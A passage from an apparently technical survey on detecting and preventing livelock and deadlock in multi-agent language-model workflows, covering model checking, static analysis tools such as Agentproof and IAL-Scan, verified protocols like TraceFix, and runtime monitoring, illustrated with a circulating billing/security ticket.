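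Calder and Miller's study includes the same three features and reports a conflict between encryption and decryption. The pairwise check finds this conflict because the encryption requirement is crude. It requires only that messages arrive encrypted, which any decryption at the other end will violate. With the more careful requirement, the pair is fine and only the trio fails. So the rarity of three-way failures may depend partly on how people write their requirements. That rarity was also observed in telephone features, and BAD GADGET, in which three routing policies conflict but no two do, shows that the pattern doesn't always hold. For a workflow of five or six agents, it is probably better to check the whole system if the model is small enough.

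### Any number of agents

Checking a system with four email clients does not prove that it will behave the same way with five. Calder and Miller solve this for their email system by replacing all the remaining clients with a single "abstract" client, which can send a message to anyone at any time. This client can do everything that any number of real clients could do to the rest of the system, and somewhat more, so a property that holds in its presence holds for any number of clients. They needed at most four ordinary clients alongside it, and found no new interactions. Miller and Calder, in *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, extend the idea to telephone systems whose features satisfy certain restrictions on the variables that control when they act.

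No method can find livelocks in advance for every system. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for every possible number of components. Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir later proved the same for livelock in rings where each process sees only its own value and that of the neighbour before it. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* relates the problem to a tiling puzzle. A livelock can be drawn as a grid with a row for each process and a column for each step. Each process's steps must fit those of its neighbour, just as the edges of adjacent tiles must match. The run repeats and the ring is closed, so the grid wraps around in both directions. A livelock therefore exists in a ring of some size exactly when the corresponding set of tiles can fill some grid of this kind, and no algorithm can decide that for every set.

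A program that tries larger and larger rings will eventually find a livelock if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever without establishing that there is none.

*Practical Livelock Analysis* offers a test that often gives an answer anyway. It pairs each step a process can take with a step by its neighbour that could have made it possible, and links the pairs that can follow one another. It then deletes every link that isn't part of a cycle, and every link for which the neighbour's own steps have no matching link, repeating this until no more can be deleted. A livelock in a ring of any size would leave some links behind, so if none remain, no ring has a livelock. This part of the test runs in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the number of rules. If some links remain, the program tries to build a livelock from them by working backwards around the ring. If it fails,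 the result is "inconclusive".

The test gave no wrong answers on 4,349 sets of rules, most of them random, when compared with an exhaustive search of rings of up to six processes. The paper does report one inconclusive result, although its summary says that the test was conclusive every time. That result came from a set of rules based on 14 tiles that can cover a plane but never in a repeating pattern, so the rules have no livelock. The test tried more than 5,000 cycles, failed to build a livelock from any of them, and returned "inconclusive". The impossibility proof shows that some uncertainty must remain in cases of this kind.

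Few agent workflows resemble these rings, in which all members, or all but one, are identical and each reacts to a single neighbour. The impossibility results also don't apply to a workflow with a fixed set of agents and a finite model, because a search of its states must end. They become relevant when a system can start new agents without limit. Its developers can then cap the number of agents and check every number up to the cap, or look for an abstract agent that can represent all the rest.

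## What can be read from an agent workflow's graph and code?

Writing a model by hand is a lot of work for a team that changes its agents every week. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) needed about 60 lines of Promela to model an email-sorting workflow with eight steps. They and several other groups have therefore built tools that extract a model from a workflow's code. Extraction takes very little time, but the model contains only what the tool is built to extract. For the billing and security agents, the model would probably leave out the two facts that cause the loop.

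### From code to graph

In a workflow graph, each node is a step, such as a call to an agent or a tool, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to another. A handoff is an edge between two agents.

Developers who use LangGraph, a popular framework, write this graph themselves. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) describes its main parts. A typed state passes through the workflow and holds data such as the user's input and the number of retries. Nodes are small functions that each do one step. Conditional edges are functions that read the state and return the next step.

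Other frameworks leave the graph implicit. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks and chooses whether they run in sequence or under a manager. In an AutoGen round-robin chat, agents take turns in the order they are listed. Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside sequential, parallel and looping groups. Agentproof converts all of these into the same kind of graph, adding a start and an exit where the framework has none. It found every node and edge in 27 test cases, although these were simplified stand-ins for real projects.

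### Can every step reach an exit?

Agentproof's test for livelock needs two searches. One starts at the entry and follows the edges forwards, to find every node that a run could reach. The other starts at the exits and follows the edges backwards, to find every node from which a run could finish. The workflow passes if the second set contains the first:

Reach(entry) ⊆ RevReach(exits)

A node in the first set but not the second is a trap, because a run can reach it but cannot finish from there. Checking only that the entry has some path to an exit would miss a trap on a side branch. The test also catches dead ends. In one of Xavier and colleagues' examples, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority email but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A separate check for nodes with no outgoing edges distinguishes such dead ends from loops.

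As with SPIN's nested searches, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Agentproof's structural checks together took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues evaluated Agentproof mainly on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each, and in which they deliberately included known kinds of mistake. Agentproof found structural defects in five of the workflows and missed none of the planted ones. One defect was a livelock in which the agents in a brainstorming group take turns speaking forever because no edge leads out of the cycle. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that these results show what the tool can detect, not how common the defects are.

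*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, based on a real incident in which a loop between agents ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. In the paper's version, one agent analyses research and passes it to another for verification, and the verifying agent always passes it back. LangGraph accepts this graph without an error, but the reverse search would find the fault because neither agent has a path to an exit.

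### Why the ticket passes

The graph for the billing and security workflow has these edges:

- from the entry to billing or to security
- from billing to security or to "closed"
- from security to billing or to "closed"

Both agents have an edge to "closed", so the backward search reaches them in one step and the workflow passes. But a ticket on an account that is both locked and disputed still circulates forever. Agentproof's soundness proof shows only that a path to an exit exists from every node, not that a run will take that path, or even that it can.

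The workflow's full state has three parts: who holds the ticket, whether the account is locked, and whether it has an open dispute. The graph records only who holds the ticket, so it merges the four open states in which billing holds it into one node, and does the same for security. Billing's edge to "closed" comes from the two states in which the account is unlocked. A ticket whose account is locked appears able to use that edge too, because the graph omits both the lock and the rule that depends on it.

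The same test works on the full table of nine states. Searching backwards from "closed" first reaches states 3, 4, 6 and 8, then states 2 and 7, and then stops. The two remaining states, 1 and 5, are the livelock.

No check that uses only the graph can reject the faulty workflow and accept a repaired version with the same nodes and edges. Suppose the company fixes the workflow by letting security unlock a disputed account before handing it to billing. Billing can then settle the dispute and close the ticket. Every ticket now closes, but the graph is the same as before.

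Agentproof assumes that a run may take any branch at any node. This is cautious when checking that something cannot happen, such as a payment without human approval, because the extra paths can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real violation. When checking whether a run can reach an exit, however, one branch that no run can take may make a trap look escapable. Xavier and colleagues mention the false alarms as a limitation, but a missed livelock is more serious here.

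Researchers who study business processes had the same problem long before language-model agents existed. Their standard requirement, soundness, includes the condition that a case can always still be completed. Trčka, van der Aalst and Sidorova, in *Data-Flow Anti-patterns*, observe that most methods for checking workflows ignore data, although data can cause many kinds of errors. *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions* (2022) likewise calls the standard definition insufficient for processes in which data affects what happens.

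de Leoni, Felli and Montali (2018), in *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models (extended version)*, define a version that includes the data. They write a state as a pair (M, α), where M is the position in the process and α gives the current value of every variable. Let (M₀, α₀) be the initial state, let M_F be the final position, and let →* mean "can lead to". The condition is:

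for every (M, α), if (M₀, α₀) →* (M, α), then (M, α) →* (M_F, α′) for some α′.

For the ticket, M is the holder and α records whether it is locked and whether it is disputed. The condition correctly fails when billing holds a locked, disputed ticket.

Adding data makes soundness harder to check. A variable such as the amount of a loan has infinitely many possible values, and if a process can do arithmetic on its variables, no algorithm can decide soundness in every case. De Leoni and colleagues restrict the conditions to comparisons with fixed values, so a few representative amounts can stand for all the others. This restriction isn't necessary for the ticket, because its two variables are each either true or false.

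Even soundness with data requires only that completion remain possible. If security can also send a locked, disputed ticket to a supervisor, the workflow is sound, but only strong fairness guarantees that the ticket will close.

### Does a limit cover the whole loop?

A developer who can't prove that a loop will end can at least make sure that something stops it. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for "infinite agentic loops," which can keep calling models, tools or agents, or keep adding to their stored state, without an effective limit.

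One of their examples comes from a project called bisheng. A function sends a conversation to a language model and checks whether the model has asked to use a tool. If it has asked for a web search, the function adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again. It returns only when the model stops asking for tools. IAL-Scan analyses such code as follows:

1. It finds the feedback paths, meaning the ways in which the result of one step can lead back to an earlier step. Some are visible loops in the code, like this one. Others exist only because of how a framework behaves, such as handoffs between agents, so IAL-Scan has a model of each of the eight frameworks it supports.
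2. It groups the steps into strongly connected components, which are sets of steps that can all reach one another. A component with at least two steps, or one step that leads back to itself, is a possible endless loop. IAL-Scan keeps it only if an agent can reach it and it does something costly or makes the stored state grow. In bisheng, the loop does both.
3. It works out what controls whether the loop continues. This may be an ordinary counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or some outside system. In bisheng it is the model's output, so IAL-Scan does not treat the visible way out as a limit.
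4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole feedback path. If an outer loop repeatedly starts an agent that may take at most ten turns, for example, that limit ends each inner run but not the outer loop.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, explain why the last check matters when agents can send work back. In their system, a step that fails can ask for a "repair", which reruns an earlier step that had already finished and restores its allowance of attempts. If each step has its own allowance of repairs, two steps can repair each other forever, and both counters will always show some allowance left. They prove that the process ends if, among other conditions, all the steps share a single allowance of R repairs. If step v may make m_v attempts between repairs, the total number of attempts is at most

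(R + 1) × Σ m_v.

Two steps with three attempts each and two shared repairs can therefore make at most 3 × 6 = 18 attempts. For the ticket, a limit of three actions per agent would be useless if the count restarted at every handoff. A limit on the total number of handoffs would stop the ticket from being passed around forever, but choosing a good limit is a separate problem.

### What IAL-Scan found and what it may have missed

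IAL-Scan's code analysis found 340 candidates in the 6,549 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded those that appeared harmless, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The six false reports all involved real loops, but each loop had a limit that IAL-Scan did not detect.

Retries without a limit were the largest group of confirmed failures, with 17 cases. Another 14 (20.6%), in 13 projects, were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. These are the closest to ping-pong, although most such conversations may end normally.

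Of the 74 failures IAL-Scan reported, 68 were real, so its precision was 91.9%. Precision doesn't measure how many failures the tool misses. To estimate that, we would need a set of projects whose failures are all known.

Hou and colleagues partly did this by having a coding agent and a directly prompted language model search the 264 projects that had produced candidates. The searches flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and manual review confirmed failures in seven of them. IAL-Scan had therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures in those projects, or about 91%. But the coding agent found only 50 of the 68 failures that IAL-Scan had reported, so it probably also missed some that IAL-Scan had not. The searches also didn't cover the other 6,285 projects, in which IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

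The language-model filter may also miss failures. When Hou and colleagues ran the whole tool three times, the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the filter kept 68, then 64, then 60 of the confirmed failures. It evidently discarded real failures on the second and third runs, and may have done so on the first.

More importantly for livelock, Hou and colleagues exclude cases in which agents make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. If the billing and security workflow had no limit on handoffs, IAL-Scan might well report it, and might well report the repaired version, in which every ticket closes, for the same reason. If the workflow had a limit of ten handoffs, IAL-Scan would classify both versions as safe, although the faulty one would still leave every locked, disputed ticket unresolved.

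### A stop that is not a finish

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes a run that finishes from one that a limit cuts off. λ_A is a small mathematical language for describing agents, and Liu derives a checker for agents' configuration files from it. In this language, an agent that repeatedly reasons and uses tools is a function that may call itself at most n times. Every option leads to another call except a "terminate" tool, which returns the current result unchanged.

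Liu proves that such an agent stops after at most n rounds, even if it never terminates on its own, provided that each call to a model or tool returns. This caps the cost, but an agent with no other way to stop will use all n rounds every time, which Liu calls forced truncation.

The checker's rules reflect this distinction. Liu ran it on 835 configurations from GitHub, with these results:

| What the checker found | Severity | Configurations |
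|---|---|---|
| No way to finish and no limit | error | 88 |
| A limit, but no explicit way to finish | warning | 95 |
| No way to finish in the file, but the framework provides one | information | 300 |

The other 352 configurations did not trigger these rules. The checker also reports an error if the limit is zero, since the agent then returns its input without doing anything. Another rule reports an error if a group chat has no limit on turns or rounds and no message that ends it.

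Configuration files are an incomplete source. Liu checked 50 reported errors of all kinds, not only those about termination, against the projects they came from. 27 were correct, a precision of 54%. In the other 23 cases, the missing item was somewhere else, usually in Python code. Extending the checker to read Python code as well resolved 22 of the 23 false alarms and raised precision to 96%. In a larger sample of 175 errors, precision rose from 51% to 100%, although for one framework, CrewAI, Liu relied on general knowledge of how it works and did not inspect each file.

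Liu's result is encouraging for developers who are willing to let a checker read all their code. But the termination rule requires only that an agent have a "terminate" tool or equivalent, and an agent could have such a tool and never call it.

### Adding labels to the graph

Apsis, a tool from Chen and colleagues, labels each step in the workflow graph with facts about its behaviour, such as which inputs it needs before it can start and how the workflow combines two results that arrive at once. They studied 783 bugs in workflows from 13 frameworks and judged that about three quarters could not be seen from the graph's connections alone.

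They then tested Apsis on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions. In the category they call "stalled and runaway workflows", it found 24% of the bugs using the wiring alone and 81% with the labels. The category also includes steps that never start, so these figures don't measure livelock detection alone. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to labels for required inputs, which help detect stalled steps but not loops.

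There is also reason to expect that the 135 bugs do not include faults like the ticket's, because Chen and colleagues included a bug only if a tool could detect the difference between the faulty workflow and its correction without running them. Repairing the ticket's fault might change just one sentence in the security agent's instructions, and Apsis does not model what such a sentence means.

Apsis also found 36 new bugs in deployed open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers fixed or confirmed all of them. Three show how a limit or an exit can be present and still fail:

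- A loop had a limit on its number of steps, but no run could reach the code that checked it.
- A counter of failures went back to zero whenever the program wrapped the agent again, so it never reached its limit. This resembles the restored allowances that Bhardwaj and colleagues warn about.
- A step that could repeat itself stopped only when a language model set a flag, and had no limit of its own.

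In the third case, the loop has an exit, but the run takes it only if the model sets the flag. Apsis can report that nothing else would stop the loop, but it cannot determine whether the model will set the flag.

### An exit that no ticket can use

These tools detect missing exits and missing limits. The ticket's problem is an exit that exists and that no locked, disputed ticket can take. Four versions of the workflow show the difference:

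| Workflow | Path to an exit | Limit on the whole loop | Fate of a locked, disputed ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent can close tickets | no | no | circulates forever |
| Original rules | yes | no | circulates forever |
| Original rules, at most ten handoffs | yes | yes | stops unresolved |
| Security may unlock disputed accounts | yes | no | closes |

The tests give the same results for the original workflow and the repaired one in the last row, and better results for the version that abandons the ticket than for the one that closes it. The tests are still worth running because they take little effort and the faults they find are real, but a pass is not evidence that the agents will finish their work.

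How much more a tool could extract depends on where the developer put the rules. If a conditional edge in LangGraph tests in code whether the account is locked or disputed, a tool could include those tests in its model, much as FeaVer did for the PathStar telephone software. A model checker would then find the loop between states 1 and 5. But if each rule is a sentence in an agent's instructions, the code contains only the list of permitted handoffs. Someone then has to translate the instructions into a model by hand, and the agents may not follow them.

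## Can agents be given coordination rules that are proved not to lock?

A developer can write the model first, check it, and derive the instructions from it, rather than translate finished instructions into a model. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the model and a model checker to find mistakes in it.

### Draft, check, repair

TraceFix starts from a description of a task in ordinary language. The description lists who takes part and what they share, but leaves open who should wait for whom. The tool then works as follows:

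1. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments) lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels on which they may send messages. Most resources are locks, which only one agent can hold at a time. Each channel runs from one agent to another and carries only certain types of message.
2. The language model writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code. PlusCal translates automatically into TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and transitions. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, its program lists the options.
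3. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, tries every option and every order of events. It looks for deadlocks and for two agents holding the same lock. It also looks for locks still held, or messages still unread, when all the agents have finished.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model reads the counterexample and edits the agents' programs. The check and the repair repeat until TLC finds nothing wrong.
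5. TraceFix copies each agent's finished program into that agent's instructions. While the agents run, a monitor rejects any attempt to use a lock, channel or message type that isn't on the list from step 1.

TraceFix normally allows at most three unread messages on a channel so that the search stays finite. TLC reports any run that would exceed this limit as a violation rather than leaving it out of the check.

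One of the test tasks has seven agents writing a survey paper: four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. Each researcher sends data to the analyst, waits for figures, and submits a section to the reviewer. In the language model's first draft, the analyst finished after serving each researcher once. TLC returned a 97-step trace that ends like this:

1. The reviewer asks one researcher to revise a section.
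2. The researcher sends the analyst new data and waits for new figures.
3. The analyst has already finished, so the figures never come.
4. The reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

The chain of waiting here ends at an agent that has left, whereas billing and security waited in a circle. TLC still reports a deadlock, because no agent can act and the work is unfinished. A tester who sent the analyst one request from each researcher would have found nothing wrong.

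The language model repaired the protocol by having the analyst stay until every researcher reports that it is done. The reviewer had a similar fault, which needed a second repair. TLC then explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks, which were easy, medium and hard versions of 16 scenarios. The language model's first protocol passed for 30 of the tasks (62.5%), but for only four of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 tasks passed after at most four repairs, and the final check took less than a minute for every task. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts.

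All nine tasks that involve locks but no messages passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers. For that task, the language model had the philosophers pick up their forks in a fixed order. Models that played the philosophers themselves in *DPBench* often deadlocked, but setting one rule for everybody is much easier than guessing what the neighbours will do.

In five repair attempts, the language model responded to TLC running out of time by lowering the limit on unread messages or simplifying what happens when an agent retries a failed step. The agents in the simulation kept the full retries, so the proof may cover a simpler protocol than the one they follow. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it semantic drift.

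### What happened when agents used the protocols

A proof about PlusCal programs is useful only if it helps the agents that receive them. Xia and colleagues ran simulations of all 48 tasks with GPT-5 mini, a small and now dated model, and injected up to two faults, such as a failed tool call, into each run. They compared four arrangements, with 432 runs of each:

- Monitored: the arrangement described above.
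- Mediated: a central program carries out all locking and messaging for the agents, so they can't break the rules.
- Prompts only: the agents receive instructions based on the same protocol, but nothing checks that they keep to its channels and message types.
- Chat only: the agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.

| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Average share of objectives met |
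|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Mediated | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
| Prompts only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

Adding the monitor to the prompts cut the rate of stuck runs by more than half. When Xia and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the monitored and mediated arrangements, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. They credit the verified protocol with this resilience, but the prompt-only agents had that protocol too, so the comparison is better evidence for enforcing a protocol than for verifying it.

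In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues took 15 tasks and gave monitored agents either a protocol that passed TLC's check or one that failed it. Across 270 runs, 31.1% of those with a failed protocol ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of those with a verified one. The difference was largest in runs with injected faults. This makes sense, because faults lead to retries, which expose mistakes such as an analyst leaving too early.

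In one of these tasks, TLC had found that a developer agent could hold the code repository and wait for the build server while another agent held the build server and waited for the repository. None of the nine runs with the faulty protocol ended in this deadlock, and without injected faults they met every objective, so ordinary testing would very likely have missed the deadlock.

These figures combine deadlock and livelock, so they don't show whether verification did anything about livelock in particular.

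Some agents with verified protocols still got stuck because they only read the programs that TLC had checked, and could depart from them. The monitor checks which lock or channel an agent uses, but not when. It will allow an agent that should take lock A before lock B to take them in the opposite order, because both locks are permitted. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of stuck runs in the main experiment to such departures.

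They suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's place in its program. It could then reject a step taken out of order, but it still couldn't make the agent take the right one. If an agent never sends a reply that another is waiting for, the monitor has no wrong step to reject.

Developers who aren't in a hurry can more simply give the whole task to one agent, which can still loop but has no other agent to wait for. In the same simulations, a single agent took about 304 seconds per run, compared with 93 for the monitored team, but cost $0.10 instead of $0.19. Each team protocol also cost about $4.33 to design.

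### A reviewer who may reject forever

TraceFix does not check liveness. TLC can, but Xia and colleagues left this check out because agents' protocols often contain legitimate loops that are not guaranteed to end. For example, a reviewer may keep rejecting a paper that never becomes good enough. A checker that required every run to finish would reject this sensible protocol.

They are right about that requirement, but without a replacement, the checks miss the circulating ticket. Suppose somebody writes the billing and security rules in PlusCal, with a message for each handoff. One of the two agents can always act, so there is no deadlock. At most one message is ever waiting. The agents never finish, so the checks for leftover locks and messages never apply. TLC would pass the protocol even though a ticket on a locked, disputed account would circulate forever.

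A weaker requirement, that the system can still finish from every state it can reach, would distinguish the two cases. The reviewer's protocol meets this requirement because approval is always an option. The ticket's protocol doesn't, because no sequence of permitted actions closes the ticket. The requirement is the soundness condition from research on business processes. TLC already visits every state within its limits, so a backward search from the finished states could test the condition with little extra computation.

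As with workflow graphs, that test would find the loop only if the protocol records the lock and the dispute. A language model drafting the protocol could easily omit both, because TraceFix checks coordination, not the content of the task.

Another possibility is to keep the liveness check and add the fairness assumption that the reviewer eventually approves. TLC then reports only loops that can continue even under that assumption.

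Xia and colleagues also argue that deadlock freedom already covers the most dangerous coordination failures. This seems doubtful, because agents in a livelock keep spending money and look busy, whereas deadlocked agents stop spending and their silence may attract attention.

### Deriving every agent's program from one workflow

TraceFix searches for deadlocks and removes them. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* describes a language in which developers cannot write a deadlock. A message sequence chart is a diagram, standardised by the International Telecommunication Union, with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message.

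The developer writes a single workflow that covers all the agents, and software derives a separate program for each one. A line such as "the planner sends the plan to the executor" becomes a send in the planner's program and a matching receive in the executor's, so no agent can wait for a message that no program sends. The analyst in the survey-paper task could not have left too early, because any line in which a researcher sends new data also makes the analyst receive it.

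When a workflow branches, the agents involved must all follow the same branch, so each choice and each loop is controlled by one agent, whose program announces every decision to the others involved. In one of the paper's examples, a planner decides whether a plan needs review. If it does, a reviewer and an executor work at the same time, and the reviewer sends a critique and the executor a result to an orchestrator. The executor may well report first. If the orchestrator handled messages as they arrived, it could take the result when its next step called for the critique, and the run could not then finish properly. In the derived programs, the planner tells the orchestrator that a review is under way, so the orchestrator waits for the critique before taking the result.

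The main theorem is that any partial run can be extended to a complete one. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, covers every well-formed workflow in the language, so developers need no search, no repairs and no limit on unread messages. The derived programs send and receive messages themselves and call a language model only for local work, such as writing the plan. Unlike TraceFix's agents, the model can't skip a message, though it can still write a bad plan.

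However, the theorem does not rule out livelock, because it assumes that every loop ends. It treats a loop's condition as if it could be true or false each time the owner checks it. Suppose a developer writes the ticket workflow as "while the ticket is open, billing hands it to security and security hands it back". According to the theorem, any partial run can be completed, since the loop could always exit at the next check. In practice the ticket never closes, so the loop never exits.

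The medical workflow, in which two models discuss a diagnosis, avoids this by limiting the number of rounds. That guarantee comes from a counter the developer added rather than from the theorem. Even with the counter, a call to a language model might never return, and the paper leaves timeouts to future work.

A language model can also write the workflow while the system is running, and the same theorem applies. In a small test, GPT-4.1 had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculators. All ten of its workflows were valid on the first attempt and ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer.

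### Putting the agents in order

Some agents have no protocol to follow because they are doing separate jobs that happen to touch the same files or servers. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to keep such agents from undermining each other's work. It shows that notifying an agent whenever something it has read changes, and letting it revise its work, can cause a livelock.

Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. With notices going both ways, the following can happen:

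A sets x to 4 → B sets y to 2 → A sets x to 1 → B sets y to ½ → …

Each change makes the other agent's result out of date, so both revise forever. Yet both would have succeeded if either had finished before the other started. The numbers keep shrinking, so a monitor that checks for repeated states would find none.

CoAgent avoids this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. If A comes first, it sets x to 4 and isn't notified of B's changes to y. B is notified that x is now 4, sets y to 2, and stops. No other agent interrupts the first, so it can finish. Once it has finished, none can interrupt the second, and so on. A fixed order of forks and a hierarchy of networks also work by preventing circular dependence.

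The agents still run at the same time, so CoAgent has to hide some of what happens out of order. If A reads y after B has changed it, CoAgent gives A the value A would have seen if it had gone first. If two changes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change and applies the earlier agent's. Each tool prepares a way to undo its effects before it acts. Payments and emails can't be undone, so they wait until every earlier agent has finished.

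Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each. They also tried two-phase locking, a standard database method in which each agent locks whatever it reads or changes and releases nothing until it is done. It averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because agents tend to read widely at the start and then need to change something the other agent has read. Resolving these deadlocks used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

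Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof of CoAgent's guarantee, which assumes that agents handle notices correctly and that they could all succeed if they ran one at a time, in whatever order. Billing and security fail the second condition on a locked, disputed account, because each needs the other to finish first. Lyu and colleagues would class that as a fault in the specification, which no ordering can fix.

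The ranking also only prevents conflicts between agents' separate jobs, which Lyu and colleagues call transactions, so an agent can still loop within its own job. If an early agent does this, every payment or email from a later agent will wait forever.

### Capping every cycle

Ranking won't work where agents need to return to an earlier step, as when one agent challenges another's work. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, which allows such cycles but limits how often each can happen. The agents propose items, review them, and may later dispute an accepted item or resubmit a rejected one.

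Without limits, agents could dispute and reinstate the same item forever. Johnson allows each item at most D disputes and R resubmissions, and sets a time limit on every review and dispute. The argument for termination is that an item can go around each cycle only a fixed number of times, and each stage takes a limited time. The total is therefore at most

(R + 1) × (t_review + D × (t_dispute + t_review) + t_max),

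where each t is a time limit. The bound is generous, because it leaves time for D disputes after every submission, although an item may have only D disputes in total.

This bound covers only the time that agents spend on an item, since an accepted item may sit for years before anyone disputes it. The bound also guarantees only that the agents stop, and they may stop without settling the dispute. If a dispute runs out of time, the protocol freezes the item and refers it to an administrator. A turn limit can also stop agents before they settle a dispute, but this protocol at least names somebody to take over. A cap on handoffs would work well for the circulating ticket if the person who received the frozen ticket were authorized to unlock the account.

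Johnson describes the argument as informal and leaves a check with TLA+ to future work. The caps also have no practical evidence behind them yet. In simulations with 100 simple software agents, not language models, disputes were so rare that the limit on how many an agent could file never took effect.

### When stricter rules finish less

In the TraceFix experiments, runs with the mediator had the lowest rate of deadlock and livelock, but only 44.7% of them met all the objectives, compared with 81.5% for the looser monitor. More than half of the mediated runs therefore missed at least one objective without being counted as deadlocked or livelocked.

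Xia and colleagues trace this to tool failures. When a tool fails unexpectedly, a monitored agent can try something else, as long as it keeps to the permitted locks and channels. The mediator follows the protocol exactly and cannot adapt if the protocol doesn't cover the failure. Runs with the mediator often met most of their objectives and then missed the last few.

Zhao and colleagues saw a more extreme result with LoopSkill, their control layer for coding agents, which produced seven correct patches in 19 runs but completed none of the runs. On the same tasks, an ordinary coding agent produced 14 correct patches out of 20, and a coding agent with a separate reviewer produced 11 out of 19. All three had 30 minutes per task, so any time LoopSkill's agents spent on its procedures left less time for the code.

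Agents using LoopSkill struggled mostly with its record-keeping. To move a task forward, an agent had to submit a request with exactly the right identifiers, file paths and digests, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The evidence, patch and report each had their own digest, and mixing them up could block a good patch. Eight runs failed because of problems with reports or patch records, and six because of problems with identities or initial set-up. In two others, an agent broke a rule before the work had properly begun.

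The remaining three runs got stuck in a way that resembles deadlock. LoopSkill had a record of sending a message but no valid acknowledgement. Sending it again might have caused another agent to do the same work twice, so the rules forbade it. The runs waited for an acknowledgement until their allowance for repairs ran out.

A long series of checks can also stop most runs, even if each is fairly easy to pass. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it would pass all ten only about 11% of the time.

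Zhao and colleagues want to keep the checks but have ordinary software, rather than a language model, calculate the identifiers and digests. They have not tested this version. It would probably remove many of LoopSkill's failures, but it wouldn't help TraceFix's mediator, whose protocol had no instructions for certain events. The designers could add a branch for every way a tool might fail, but branches and retries made TLC run out of time on some of the hardest tasks.

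## Can a monitor recognise a livelock while it is happening?

Agents can get stuck even with a protocol that has passed every check, because they may depart from it or meet an event it doesn't cover. Developers also need to watch the system while it runs. In runtime verification, a monitor program reads the trace of a running system and checks it against a stated property. The monitor needs no model of the system, so it works even when nobody can inspect the agents' rules. But it can check only one run, and only the part that has already happened.

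### True, false or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, allow a monitor three verdicts on a property:

- True: every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property.
- False: no possible continuation satisfies it.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Their example is a rule that a program must finish initialising before it starts any threads (parts that run side by side). The verdict is undecided until either a thread starts, which makes it false, or initialisation finishes, which makes it true whatever happens later.

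The monitor runs two automata side by side, one for the property and one for its negation. Before the run, it discards every state from which an automaton could not accept any infinite continuation. During the run, the verdict is false if the property's automaton has no state left to move to, and true if the negation's automaton has none. The monitor therefore reaches each verdict at the earliest step that justifies it.

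For the billing and security agents, the possible verdicts are as follows:

| Requirement | Can the verdict be true? | Can it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing never settles a dispute on a locked account | no | yes |
| This ticket eventually closes | yes | no |
| This ticket closes within ten handoffs | yes | yes |
| Whenever this ticket opens, it later closes | no | no |

"Eventually closes" is a liveness property, so no finite trace can make it false. If tickets can reopen, a monitor can't confirm the requirement either, because a closed ticket may open again. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" when no continuation can lead to a verdict, and for this requirement every trace is ugly from the start. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows that monitors can partly check some properties that have ugly traces, but this requirement is not one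 of them.

Changing the verdicts doesn't help much. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes splitting "undecided" into "currently true" and "currently false". The verdict for every open ticket is then "currently false", whether the ticket arrived a second ago or has circulated for a month. If "eventually" is instead taken to mean "by the end of the finite trace", every open ticket is a violation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recommends keeping the infinite-trace meaning even for run-time checks.

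A workable livelock detector therefore has to use extra knowledge about the agents or replace "eventually" with some kind of deadline.

### Deadlock is easier

A monitor can find a deadlock using a wait-for graph, in which each agent is a node and an arrow runs from each waiting agent to each agent it is waiting for. If agents need everything they are waiting for and never give up, the agents on any cycle of arrows are deadlocked.

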